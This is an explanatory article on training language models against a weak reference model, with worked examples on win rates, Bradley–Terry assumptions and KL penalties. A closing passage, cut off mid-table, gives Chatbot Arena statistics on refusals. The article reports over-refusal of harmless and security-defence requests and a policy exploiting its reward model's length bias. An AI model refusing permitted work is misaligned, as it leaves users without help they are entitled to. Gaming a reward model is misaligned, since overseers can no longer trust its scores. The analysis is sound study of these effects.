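# Language models trained to beat a weak reference model: when the gain is specific to that opponent

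## What it means to train a model to beat a reference

Preference training uses judgements between pairs of answers to change how a language model responds. It comes after two other stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the next step, preference training, as turning comparisons between possible answers into a training objective.

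Every comparison needs a second answer, which often comes from one fixed model, the reference policy ("reference" for short). The reference is usually the SFT model. "Policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training pushes the new policy towards answers that a judge prefers to the reference's.

An 80% win rate in these comparisons doesn't show what the policy has learned. If the SFT model refuses harmless requests, answers in a single line or writes in a peculiar style, the policy can win many comparisons by avoiding those faults. It may do no better than before against an opponent without them.

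### Comparisons, judges and win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, split a preference comparison into a prompt, an answer from each of two competitors, and a label for the better answer. The experimenter chooses the prompts and the competitors, and a judge supplies the label. The judge may be a person, a language model instructed to compare answers, or a preference model trained on people's past choices. Judges are not perfectly consistent, so the theory uses P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y.

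The win rate of a policy π against an opponent μ averages that probability over prompts and over the answers of both models:

W(π, μ) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x), with x from the prompts, y from π and y′ from μ

A model scores exactly 50% against a copy of itself when ties count as half a win. Zhang and Ranganath proved that win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both the judge's preferences and how often each model produces each answer. Their theorem gives no reason to prefer one opponent to another, and a win rate is incomplete unless the opponent is named.

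To turn the measure into a training objective, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, subtract a cost for moving away from a reference policy:

maximise W(π, μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and τ sets how heavily it is penalised. Training includes this penalty because the judge is usually a learned model that makes errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy which maximises a learned reward alone may exploit those errors.

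Many training pipelines use a reward model to score each answer and train the policy to maximise its average score, with no explicit opponent. This practice relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has one score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If this assumption holds, a single policy is best against every opponent. Whether a policy can exploit a weak reference therefore depends heavily on how far real judgements depart from the assumption.

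### The reference as opponent and as anchor

The objective trains a policy to beat the answers of a policy μ without moving too far from a policy π_ref. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use separate symbols for these two in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* but note that they are usually the same model.

Convenience explains much of this. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that practitioners almost always tie the KL penalty to the initial SFT model, so that model is already loaded. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that it needs only forward passes (running the model without updating it), though even these take some compute at scale. Because the model is frozen, developers can sample its answers once and store them. Keeping several opponents takes more storage and compute, which Munos and colleagues consider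 a real constraint for large language models.

A fixed opponent also makes training steadier. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compared two ways of rewarding a policy's sampled answers: by their wins over one another, and by their wins over stored answers from a fixed reference policy. The second method generally did as well or better, which they attribute to the stability of a reference that does not change with the policy. It can also require fewer judgements, since comparing every pair among sixteen samples takes 120, while comparing each sample with one stored answer takes 16.

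In practice, the opponent can be separate from the anchor, the model in the KL penalty. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance made the policy compete with a ground-truth answer for each prompt while the KL penalty kept it near the initial policy. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes opponent answers that came from several models. For each prompt, the developers kept the first candidate, in a fixed order of priority, that passed checks for being accurate and up to date. Reflection AI and Wang and colleagues both call such stored answers "anchors", but the word is better kept for the model in the KL penalty. A weak anchor keeps the policy close to weak answers, whereas a weak opponent changes which answers win. An experimenter can therefore isolate the opponent's effect most cleanly by replacing the opponent and leaving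 the anchor alone.

### One prompt, followed through training

Wang and colleagues use the question of why the sky appears blue as an example. Suppose the reference always returns its most likely answer, one line saying that molecules scatter shorter wavelengths of light more strongly. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and samples three answers. Answer A rephrases that line. Answer B is a paragraph that also explains why the sky is not violet and why sunsets are red. Answer C spreads the explanation over a page, with headings, a history of optics and a closing offer of further help.

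The judge compares each answer with the reference's line. Suppose it prefers A half the time, and B and C 80% of the time each (the numbers in this example are invented). A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains. The average here is 0.7, so A is 0.2 below it and B and C are 0.1 above. The update makes B and C somewhat more likely. It makes A less likely because the other answers in its group scored higher, not because A is a worse answer than before.

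Over many such updates the shares shift towards a limit that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give in closed form. The best policy's probability for an answer is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ) / τ)

With τ at 0.1, an advantage of 30 percentage points multiplies an answer's odds by e³, or about 20. If the SFT model gave A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, training leads here:

| Answer | Share before | Share after | Chance of beating the reference's line | Chance of beating paragraph B |
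|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one line | 80% | 16.6% | 50% | 20% |
| B, a paragraph | 10% | 41.7% | 80% | 50% |
| C, a padded page | 10% | 41.7% | 80% | 30% |

The policy's win rate against the reference rises from 56% to 75%. Dropping A, the one-liner, would raise it to 80%, but the extra KL penalty would outweigh the five-point gain, so the policy still gives A a sixth of the time.

B and C received exactly the same training signal. Both seem to offer much more than the one-line reference, so comparing them with it doesn't distinguish the good paragraph from the padded page.

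Training against a weak opponent can also saturate. Once the policy beats the opponent almost every time, all the samples for a prompt earn nearly the same reward, so comparing them gives the policy little to learn from. Reflection AI saw this when choosing opponents for its Beam model. Training was saturated from the start when the opponent's answers were too easy to beat, and it became saturated by the end with answers from mid-sized models. Xu and colleagues see some benefit in saturation, because it keeps the policy from over-optimising on prompts it already wins. A saturated win rate is still a poor guide to further progress.

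### Gains that depend on the opponent

Against an opponent that answers with paragraph B, the policy's win rate rises from 24% before training to 37% after (last column of the table). That is a rise of 13 points, compared with 19 against the reference. If each answer had one fixed score, C would tie with B, since both beat the one-liner equally often, and the win rate against B would rise from 26% to 45%, the full 19 points. The shortfall of about six points is an opponent-specific gain, meaning a rise in win rate against one opponent that is not matched by the expected rise against others. The part that does carry over is called transfer.

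Some evidence suggests that real judgements shift in this way. Reflection AI collected fresh human ratings every two weeks during development and found that coverage, meaning how fully an answer deals with the request, mattered most to people when the checkpoints were early and weak. With later, stronger checkpoints, focus mattered more and coverage less. The policy changed in this case, so the finding is only suggestive about a change of opponent, but this pattern would make a padded page win early and lose later.

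*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a small game to show a gain that is entirely specific to one opponent. Two sides take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent goes first and takes two, leaving six. The player will now lose against correct play, because after either move the opponent can leave three stones. The player wins exactly when the opponent's reply is a mistake, so one move is better than the other only if it draws more mistakes from this particular opponent. The paper's opponent learns from its losses, but a frozen reference does not, so a trick that works on the reference keeps working throughout training. Developers of game-playing systems have guarded against related problems for years. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) reports that the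 Go program AlphaGo trained against a pool of its earlier versions, adding one every 500 iterations, to avoid overfitting to its current self.

Opponent-specific gains are easily confused with judge exploits. A tennis player makes an opponent-specific gain when she discovers that her regular partner cannot return a high ball to the backhand and then plays little else. If she instead notices that the umpire gives close calls to whoever shouts first, and starts shouting first, she is using a judge exploit. She will win more points against anybody, but only while that umpire is in the chair.

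Under Reflection AI's first training recipe, scores in the company's held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The reward model also favoured longer answers, and the developers eventually subtracted a penalty for length. Developers can fix this kind of judge exploit by improving the judge, and they can check for it by using a different judge. When Reflection AI asked human raters to compare Beam with GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, Beam won 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% that the company's automated judge had predicted. This agreement is good evidence against a large judge exploit at the end of training. It does not by itself rule out an opponent-specific gain, because human raters may reward such a gain as readily as an automated judge does.

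A real improvement can also be mistaken for a gain specific to one opponent. Suppose the player and her partner learned from the same coach and both double-fault constantly. She fixes the habit and starts beating her partner, but she may win only half her matches against club players who never had it. Someone who saw only those two results might conclude that she hadn't really improved.

The same error is easy to make with language models. Suppose a reference model refuses a fifth of all prompts, the judge always prefers an answer to a refusal, and training changes the model only by eliminating its refusals. The trained policy beats the reference 60% of the time. Against a third model that also never refuses but is otherwise identical to the reference, it scores 50%, so its advantage seems to have disappeared. But before training, the model would have scored 50% against the reference and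 40% against the third model. Training raised its win rate by ten points against both, so the gain transferred completely. Testing for transfer therefore requires comparing the change in win rate against each opponent, not just the win rate after training.

Measuring how much of a policy's gain over a weak reference carries over to other opponents requires its results against both. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against stored answers from a fixed reference policy and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The policy scored 39.4%, up from 27.4% for the SFT model. Both the opponent and the judge differed from those in training, so at least part of the gain was general. If one score per model were enough to predict win rates, an improvement of that size would correspond to a win rate of roughly 63% over the SFT model. If a policy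 with the same twelve-point gain against GPT-4 Turbo beat its SFT model 90% of the time, the gap between 63% and 90% would need another explanation.

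## Theory: when a weak reference can be exploited

Zhang and Ranganath proved that if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and nothing limits how far the policy can change, the policy that does best against any one opponent, including a weak reference, also does best against every other. The policy can exploit a weak reference when either condition fails. Real judges may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, and in practice something always limits the policy, even if it is only the KL penalty.

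### One score, one best policy

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the score of answer y. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that y beats y′ as

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are level.

For any prompt, and any answer y′ that an opponent might give, raising r(y) raises the chance that y beats y′. The win rate of y against that opponent is the average of these chances over the opponent's answers, so it rises too. The answer with the highest score therefore has the highest win rate against every opponent. A policy's win rate is an average over the answers it gives, so no policy can do better than one that always gives the top-scoring answer.

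Zhang and Ranganath assume finite scores and a model flexible enough to represent the best policy. Their result also covers objectives that reward some increasing function of the win probability, such as its logarithm.

Suppose the reference refuses everything and a refusal scores −5, while three candidate answers score 0, 1 and 2. The answers beat the refusal 99.3%, 99.8% and 99.9% of the time. These win rates are very close, but they are in the same order as the scores, so unlimited training would still end at the best answer.

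The only property of σ that the proof uses is that it increases. The proof needs only a single ranking of the answers that holds against every opponent, which is a much weaker assumption than the full Bradley–Terry model. But a judge can violate this assumption without being erratic.

### A better answer with a worse record

Someone asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. (The letters below have nothing to do with those in the earlier example.) Answer C is terse: "Use salt." This is what the reference says. Answer A is showy, with bold headings and ten tips, some of which contradict each other. Answer B is thorough, a plain paragraph with the right steps in the right order. A stronger model gives answer D, which is both thorough and well laid out. The policy can learn to give A, B or C, and these invented figures are their win rates:

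| Answer | Against C | Against A | Against B | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, showy | 95% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| B, thorough | 80% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| C, terse | 50% | 5% | 20% | 10% |

Training against C selects A, because A wins 95% of the time against C and B wins 80%. But B beats A head to head, and wins 45% of the time against D, compared with 25% for A. A is the best response to only one of the four opponents in the table, C.

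The answers can be ranked D, B, A, C, with each beating every answer below it, so the example contains no cycle. But it violates a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, this condition requires i to beat k at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. B beats A 70% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time, so B would have to beat C at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 80% of the time.

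The rule has two milder versions. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that i beat k at least as often as the smaller of the two rates, here 70%, and weak stochastic transitivity lowers the minimum to 50%. The example satisfies both, so checking this judge only for cycles would reveal no problem. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that the strong version implies the moderate, the moderate implies the weak, and a model with one score per competitor satisfies all three.

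Strong stochastic transitivity also means that competitors can be put in a single ranking, where a higher-ranked one does at least as well against any given opponent as a lower-ranked one. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018) found no published proof that the two definitions are equivalent, so they gave one in *To stay discovered*. The argument about best policies relies on the second definition. If it holds, the top-ranked answer is a best response to every opponent. Otherwise, the order of some pair of answers must depend on the opponent, but this does no harm if both answers are too poor for training to choose.

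The older evidence on how often human judgements break the rule is fairly reassuring. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) cites work going back to the 1950s in which single-score models often fitted people's choices badly but strong stochastic transitivity usually held. But those studies compared items that nobody had optimised. Training searches a huge space of answers for whatever beats the reference most often, so it could find exceptions that a sample of ordinary choices would miss.

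Shah and colleagues also give an example of preferences that a single score per option cannot represent. A buyer always chooses the more fuel-efficient of two cars if it goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre. If the gap is smaller, the buyer chooses by comfort, with some randomness. The four cars manage 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and rank in the same order for comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4 (6/8 against 5/8). With one score per car, car 1 would then have to beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 only 7/8 of the time, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it goes 12 kilometres further on a litre.

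In that example, one ranking still holds against every opponent because the most economical car is also the most comfortable. Now suppose the most detailed answer is not usually the most accurate. A judge always picks the more detailed answer if the gap in detail is 10 units or more, and otherwise picks the more accurate one. The showy answer (A) has 12 units of detail, the thorough one (B) has 8 and the terse one (C) has none. A always beats C because the gap is 12 units. B leads C by only 8, so accuracy decides, and B sometimes loses. A and B are only 4 units apart, so accuracy decides there too, and B usually wins. This simple and not unreasonable rule produces almost the pattern in the table.

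### Cycles

A small change to the answers that judge compares produces a true cycle. Suppose the terse answer (C) is the most accurate, followed by the thorough one (B) and then the showy one (A). Then A beats C on detail, while C usually beats B and B usually beats A on accuracy. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) likewise attributes systematic cycles to objects having several aspects, with different aspects deciding different comparisons.

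Cycles can also arise when every judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three people. From best to worst, the first person ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, the second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. If a judge is drawn at random from this group, each answer has a different best response. Training against answer 2 selects answer 1, which wins 67% of the time against answer 2 but only 33% of the time against answer 3.

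Their other example uses dice, and here the cycle is between policies. Each policy picks one of three numbers at random, and the higher number wins:

| Policy | Numbers | Beats | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | policy 2 | 5/9 |
| 2 | 1, 6, 8 | policy 3 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | policy 1 | 5/9 |

In the first row, the 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, and the 9 beats all three, which gives five wins in nine equally likely pairs.

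In the dice game, the judge always ranks the higher number first, so a policy free to choose any number would always play 9 and beat all three opponents. The cycle exists only because the choice is restricted to three fixed mixtures of numbers. A cycle between trained models therefore does not prove that the judge has circular preferences over answers, because cycles can also occur when the judge has one consistent ranking.

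### What the KL penalty does to an exploit

In practice, training rarely reaches a best response, because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. A short calculation with the closed form given earlier shows how much of an exploit remains.

Write w(y) for the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the opponent. For one prompt, with sums over all possible answers, the objective is

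J(π) = Σ π(y) · w(y) − τ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Now define a candidate solution,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y) / τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

w(y) = τ · log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z

Putting this into the objective makes the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π\*)

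The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

In the tablecloth example, suppose the reference serves as both opponent and anchor, and gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. Against it, A wins 89.5% of the time, B 78% and C 46.25%. With τ = 0.1, the weights for A, B and C are 0.05 · e^8.95, 0.05 · e^7.8 and 0.90 · e^4.625, or about 385, 122 and 92. Dividing by their sum gives roughly 64% A, 20% B and 15% C. The penalty preserves some of the reference's behavior, but the showy answer, A, is still more than three times as common as the thorough one, B.

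A and B were equally likely before training, so the ratio of their probabilities afterwards is exp(0.115 / τ), where 0.115 is the difference between their win rates. The ratio is 3.2 here. Halving τ to 0.05 would raise it to 10, and raising τ to 1 would reduce it to 1.1. A strong penalty suppresses the exploit, but it also suppresses everything else that training might teach.

How often the reference gives each answer matters just as much. If it still gave C 90% of the time but gave B more than 3.2 times as often as A, the thorough answer would stay ahead after training. Under a KL penalty, an exploit is much easier to learn if the reference occasionally produces it than if it almost never does.

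Changing the opponent is another option. Munos and colleagues propose training towards a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that is a best response to itself once the KL penalty is counted. In the formula, the policy then appears on both sides:

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a policy may be less specific to the fixed distribution that supplied the data. It also proves that this equilibrium is the optimum of an existing method, Identity Policy Optimisation, if both answers in each comparison come from the current policy instead of a stored dataset.

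Solving the equation for the tablecloth example, with the same judge, the same anchor and the same τ, gives a very different policy:

| | Reference | Trained against the reference | Trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A, showy | 5% | 64% | 19% |
| Share of B, thorough | 5% | 20% | 55% |
| Share of C, terse | 90% | 15% | 26% |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 80.5% | 71.9% |
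| Win rate against D | 12.5% | 26.8% | 32.2% |

As the policy gives C less often, the showy answer gets fewer easy wins against it, and B's advantage over A begins to matter. The policy trained against itself does worse against the reference and better against D.

The exploiting policy has improved against D too, from 12.5% to 26.8%, since even the showy answer is better than "Use salt." But because it was trained against the weak reference, it missed a further gain of about five points. In this example the exploit wastes part of the training without undoing it, so a test that checked only whether the policy had improved against a stronger opponent would miss the exploit.

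When a policy is trained against itself, the equilibrium guarantees nothing about D, because the policy can't give D as an answer. This training also doesn't remove judge exploits, since they don't depend on the opponent.

### When training names no opponent

Pipelines that maximise a reward model's average score avoid the problem if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Zhang and Ranganath show that the log-odds that y beats y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), so maximising the average log-odds means maximising the average of r(y) minus a constant that depends on the opponent. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, with or without a KL penalty.

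If the judge does not follow the Bradley–Terry model, scores fitted to its judgments depend on which model supplied the answers being compared. Suppose developers fit a single score per answer to a large number of comparisons between answers sampled from some model. Munos and colleagues proved that these scores correctly predict each answer's average win rate against that model, even when they mispredict individual pairs. Higher scores therefore go to the answers that do best against the model that supplied the data.

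In the tablecloth example, comparisons sampled from the reference would give A a higher score than B, since A wins 89.5% of the time against that mixture and B only 78%. A would stay ahead as long as C made up more than 57% of the data. A policy trained on those scores would learn the showy answer even though the reference was never used as its opponent in training. New comparisons sampled from the improved policy would eventually put B ahead, but only after C had become much rarer.

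The preference model of Zhang and colleagues gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. The chance that one answer beats another depends on how their lists combine, so the model can represent cyclic preferences. On cyclic data, it was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

More accurate predictions do not remove the exploit, though. A perfect model of the tablecloth judge would predict that A beats C 95% of the time, and a policy trained against C would still choose A. The choice of opponent has to change too. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a model of this type to compare each sampled answer with the policy's other samples for the same prompt. They also rescale each dimension of quality so that none can dominate merely by having larger numbers. They are mainly concerned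 with judge exploits, arguing that a single score is an incomplete summary of quality and that training tends to push on whichever aspect the score is most sensitive to. But comparing answers with other current samples also removes the fixed weak opponent.

### Saturation and easy wins

Even with a perfect Bradley–Terry judge, a weak reference can distort training in one way. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the same improvement in score raises it less and less as the policy pulls ahead. Raising an answer's score from 3 to 4 lifts its win rate by 2.9 points (from 95.3% to 98.2%) against an opponent with a score of 0, but by 23 points (from 50% to 73.1%) against an opponent with a score of 3.

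This wouldn't matter if the policy had no limits, because the better answer still wins more often. Under a KL penalty, however, how strongly training favors the better answer depends on the size of the difference in win probability. For the two answers scored 3 and 4, with τ = 0.1, training against the weak opponent multiplies the odds of giving the better one by exp(0.029 / 0.1), or about 1.3. Training against the stronger opponent multiplies them by 10.

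If training can change the policy only a limited amount, it will then make the changes that most easily add wins. Suppose factual questions and requests for advice are equally common, and training can raise the policy's score by one point on only one of them. On factual questions, the policy and the reference both score 0. On requests for advice, the policy already scores 3 and the reference scores 0. A stronger opponent scores 3 on both.

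| Where the point goes | Gain against the reference | Gain against the stronger opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, from 0 to 1 | 23.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Advice, from 3 to 4 | 2.9 points | 23.1 points |

Each gain applies to only half the prompts, so the overall win rate rises by half as much. Training against the reference would put the point into factual questions, while training against the stronger opponent would put it into advice. Either would be a real improvement, and the judge is not at fault. The weak reference changes which improvement comes first, and the win rate against it overstates how much that improvement helps against other opponents.

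Munos and colleagues constructed a case in which a restriction changes the best policy even on a single prompt. There are three answers: poor, fair and excellent. Fair beats poor with odds of 2 to 1, excellent beats poor with odds of 9 to 1, and excellent beats fair with odds of 9 to 2, all of which fits the Bradley–Terry model. The policy may give the excellent answer only if it gives the poor one twice as often. They used the case to show that the policy with the highest average score can lose, narrowly, to another permitted policy. Their figures also show an effect of the opponent:

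| Permitted policy | Win rate against the poor answer | Win rate against the excellent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always fair | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| Poor two-thirds of the time, excellent one-third | 63.3% | 23.3% |

A fair answer already beats a poor opponent most of the time, so an excellent answer adds little and the steady policy wins more often. The riskier policy wins more often when the opponent is excellent, because only its occasional excellent answers have much chance of winning. Real training has no rule quite like this one, but a KL penalty can similarly tie the probabilities of different answers together.

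Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for saturation in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They consider two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Maximising the raw Bradley–Terry score, with a penalty weight of 1, favours the second answer over the first by an extra factor of about 10. But if the reference answer is good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. They propose maximising the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference answer instead, which cuts the factor to 1.01. Training then concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly, and puts less weight on reaching very high scores, which may reflect errors in the reward model.

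This remedy depends on a well-chosen reference. The transformed reward grows roughly in step with the score up to the reference answer's level and flattens quickly above it, so training does little to improve answers that are already above that level. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues advise setting it at a good answer that the model can reach. For helpfulness, they drew 64 answers to each prompt from the SFT model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that", because a refusal is harmless enough. They warn against using canned answers like these for helpfulness. Almost any attempt to help would score well above a refusal, where the reward is nearly flat, so training would do little to turn a passable answer into a good one.

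### Predicting how much should transfer

Saturation makes raw gains hard to compare, since 10 points against one opponent may represent a much larger improvement than 10 points against another. Odds are easier to work with. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that i beats j are e^(r(i) − r(j)). Multiplying the odds for i against j by the odds for j against k cancels the score of j and leaves the odds for i against k:

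odds(policy beats third model) = odds(policy beats reference) × odds(reference beats third model)

Suppose a policy beats its reference 80% of the time, and the reference beats a third model 10% of the time. The odds are 4 and 1/9, and their product, 4/9, corresponds to a win rate of 4/13, or about 31%.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this rule to a 1955 paper by Good, who called for "transitivity of odds". It also shows the converse, that if the rule holds for every set of three competitors, each must have a score that fits the Bradley–Terry model. The rule is therefore a complete test of the model, at least when the win rates are known exactly.

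They give an equivalent version of the rule that is easier to picture. Suppose each of three competitors plays the other two once. If the rule holds, the two circular results, in which everybody wins once, are equally likely. In the tablecloth example, the chance that B beats A, A beats C and C beats B is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 13.3%. The chance of the opposite circle is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.2%. The first circle is 11 times as likely as the second, so no set of scores could produce these win rates.

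Applied to the same example, the rule shows how far a win rate against the reference can mislead. The terse answer C beats D 10% of the time, and the forecasts for the other two follow from their records against C:

| Answer | Win rate against C | Predicted against D | Actual against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, showy | 95% | 68% | 25% |
| B, thorough | 80% | 31% | 45% |

A falls 43 points short of its forecast, so its opponent-specific gain is large. B does 14 points better than its forecast because it is stronger than its record against C indicates.

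The forecast also gives a standard for judging a rise in win rate. A policy that starts as a copy of C and learns to give B gains 30 points against C, from 50% to 80%. The rule predicts a gain of only 21 points against D, from 10% to 31%, so the smaller gain against D would not be a sign of an exploit. A policy that learns to give A gains 45 points against C, and the rule predicts a gain of 58 points against D, where there is more room for improvement, but it actually gains only 15. The same calculation can be applied to published win rates between whole models, although averaging over prompts of unequal difficulty can break the rule even when every answer has a fixed score.

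## Comparison data on refusals: how many wins a refusing reference gives away

The win rates in the tablecloth example were invented, but measured ones exist for refusals. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type a prompt, read answers from two language models, and vote for one of them or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) used 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* to measure how often a refusal wins. The study involved no preference training, so it can indicate how many wins a refusing reference gives away, but not what a policy would learn from them.

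### How often a refusal wins

Pasch started with 57,477 comparisons and kept those with one prompt and one answer from each model, because in longer conversations users may be reacting to earlier turns or trying to persuade a model. An answer counted as an ethical refusal if it declined on grounds such as law, morality or safety, and as a technical refusal if the model said it lacked the information or ability to answer, such as access to the live gold price. Answers that expressed a reservation but still attempted the task counted as disclaimers, and the rest counted as normal.

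Labelling all 100,000 answers by hand would have cost too much, so Pasch labelled 3,500 and trained a classifier on them. The 3,500 came from comparisons in which at least one answer contained a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing. Its errors probably make the measured win rate for refusals slightly too high, since normal answers mislabelled as refusals still win as often as other normal answers.

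| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

The last column is the most useful for thinking about a refusing reference because it covers only prompts that one model answered normally. The overall figures include prompts that both models refused.

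Many of the comparisons behind the 4% win rate were ties, so ethical refusals lost less than 96% of the time. Across all opponents, they lost 51% and tied 41%. Some of those ties must be between two refusals, so the loss rate against normal answers alone should be above 51%. In Pasch's regression, which adjusts for the models involved and for the length and relevance of the answers, an ethical refusal raises the chance of losing by 32 percentage points. Normal answers lose about a third of the time, so as a rough estimate, an ethical refusal should lose to a normal answer about 65% of the time and tie about 31%.

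A normal answer scores about 80% against an ethical refusal if ties count as half a win, and 94% if ties are left out. By the same estimate, it scores about 68% against a technical refusal when ties count as half a win.

### Breaking down a win rate by the reference's answers

A single win rate hides how much of it comes from refusals. Let q be the share of prompts that the reference refuses. Then

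W(π, μ) = q · W_refused + (1 − q) · W_answered

where W_refused is the policy's win rate on the prompts the reference refuses, and W_answered its win rate on the rest. The same breakdown works for any sorting of the reference's answers into types.

The reference again refuses a fifth of all prompts, and the policy differs from it only in answering them. This time the judge occasionally prefers the refusal, so the policy wins 95% of the comparisons on those prompts instead of all of them. Its overall win rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%, or 59%.

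Suppose a stronger opponent never refuses, and the policy's ordinary answers beat it 20% of the time and its refusals 2% of the time. Before the change, when the policy refused 20% of prompts, it scored 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%. Afterwards it never refuses and scores 20%. The change that gained nine points against the reference gains only 3.6 against this opponent.

That is almost entirely the effect of facing a better opponent, although it looks like an opponent-specific gain. If a refusal beats an ordinary answer 5% of the time, and an ordinary answer beats the strong model 20% of the time, the odds rule predicts that a refusal will beat the strong model 1.3% of the time. Replacing refusals with ordinary answers should then add 18.7 points on the affected prompts, and it adds 18. Applying the rule to the overall win rates instead would forecast 22% and produce a misleading shortfall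 of two points. The breakdown avoids this error by treating the affected prompts separately.

The effect is much smaller with Pasch's figures than in the example. Each refusal greatly lowers the reference's chance of winning, but only 5.9% of the Arena answers were refusals. If a reference refused that often, with the same mix of ethical and technical refusals, a policy that answered everything would gain about 1.4 points, counting ties as half.

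A reference that refuses more often gives away more wins, and how often a model refuses depends heavily on what people ask. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public test collections in August 2026. The models refused few of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in the older collections. But on real requests from people defending computer systems, Scale Labs found outright refusals in 12.2% of conversations. The rate was zero for analysing logs, 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points). If a reference refused 43.8% of prompts on ethical grounds, and voters reacted as they did on the Arena, a model that answered those prompts would gain about 13 points.

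These figures are for finished products. An SFT model may refuse more or less often, depending on the example answers it was trained to imitate, so developers would need to measure q for their own reference model.

Models still tend to justify refusals on ethical grounds, the kind of reason that voters punish most. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most of the models justified their refusals this way.

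Refusals can also change how whole models compare. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, analysed votes from the same website, since renamed LMArena. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete with them on risky prompts.

### Which refusals lose most

Pasch ran an automated OpenAI filter for harmful content over every prompt that had received an ethical refusal, to separate sensitive prompts from innocuous ones. The filter flagged only 30% of the refused prompts. Many of the rest were jokes or questions about cheating in video games.

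| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
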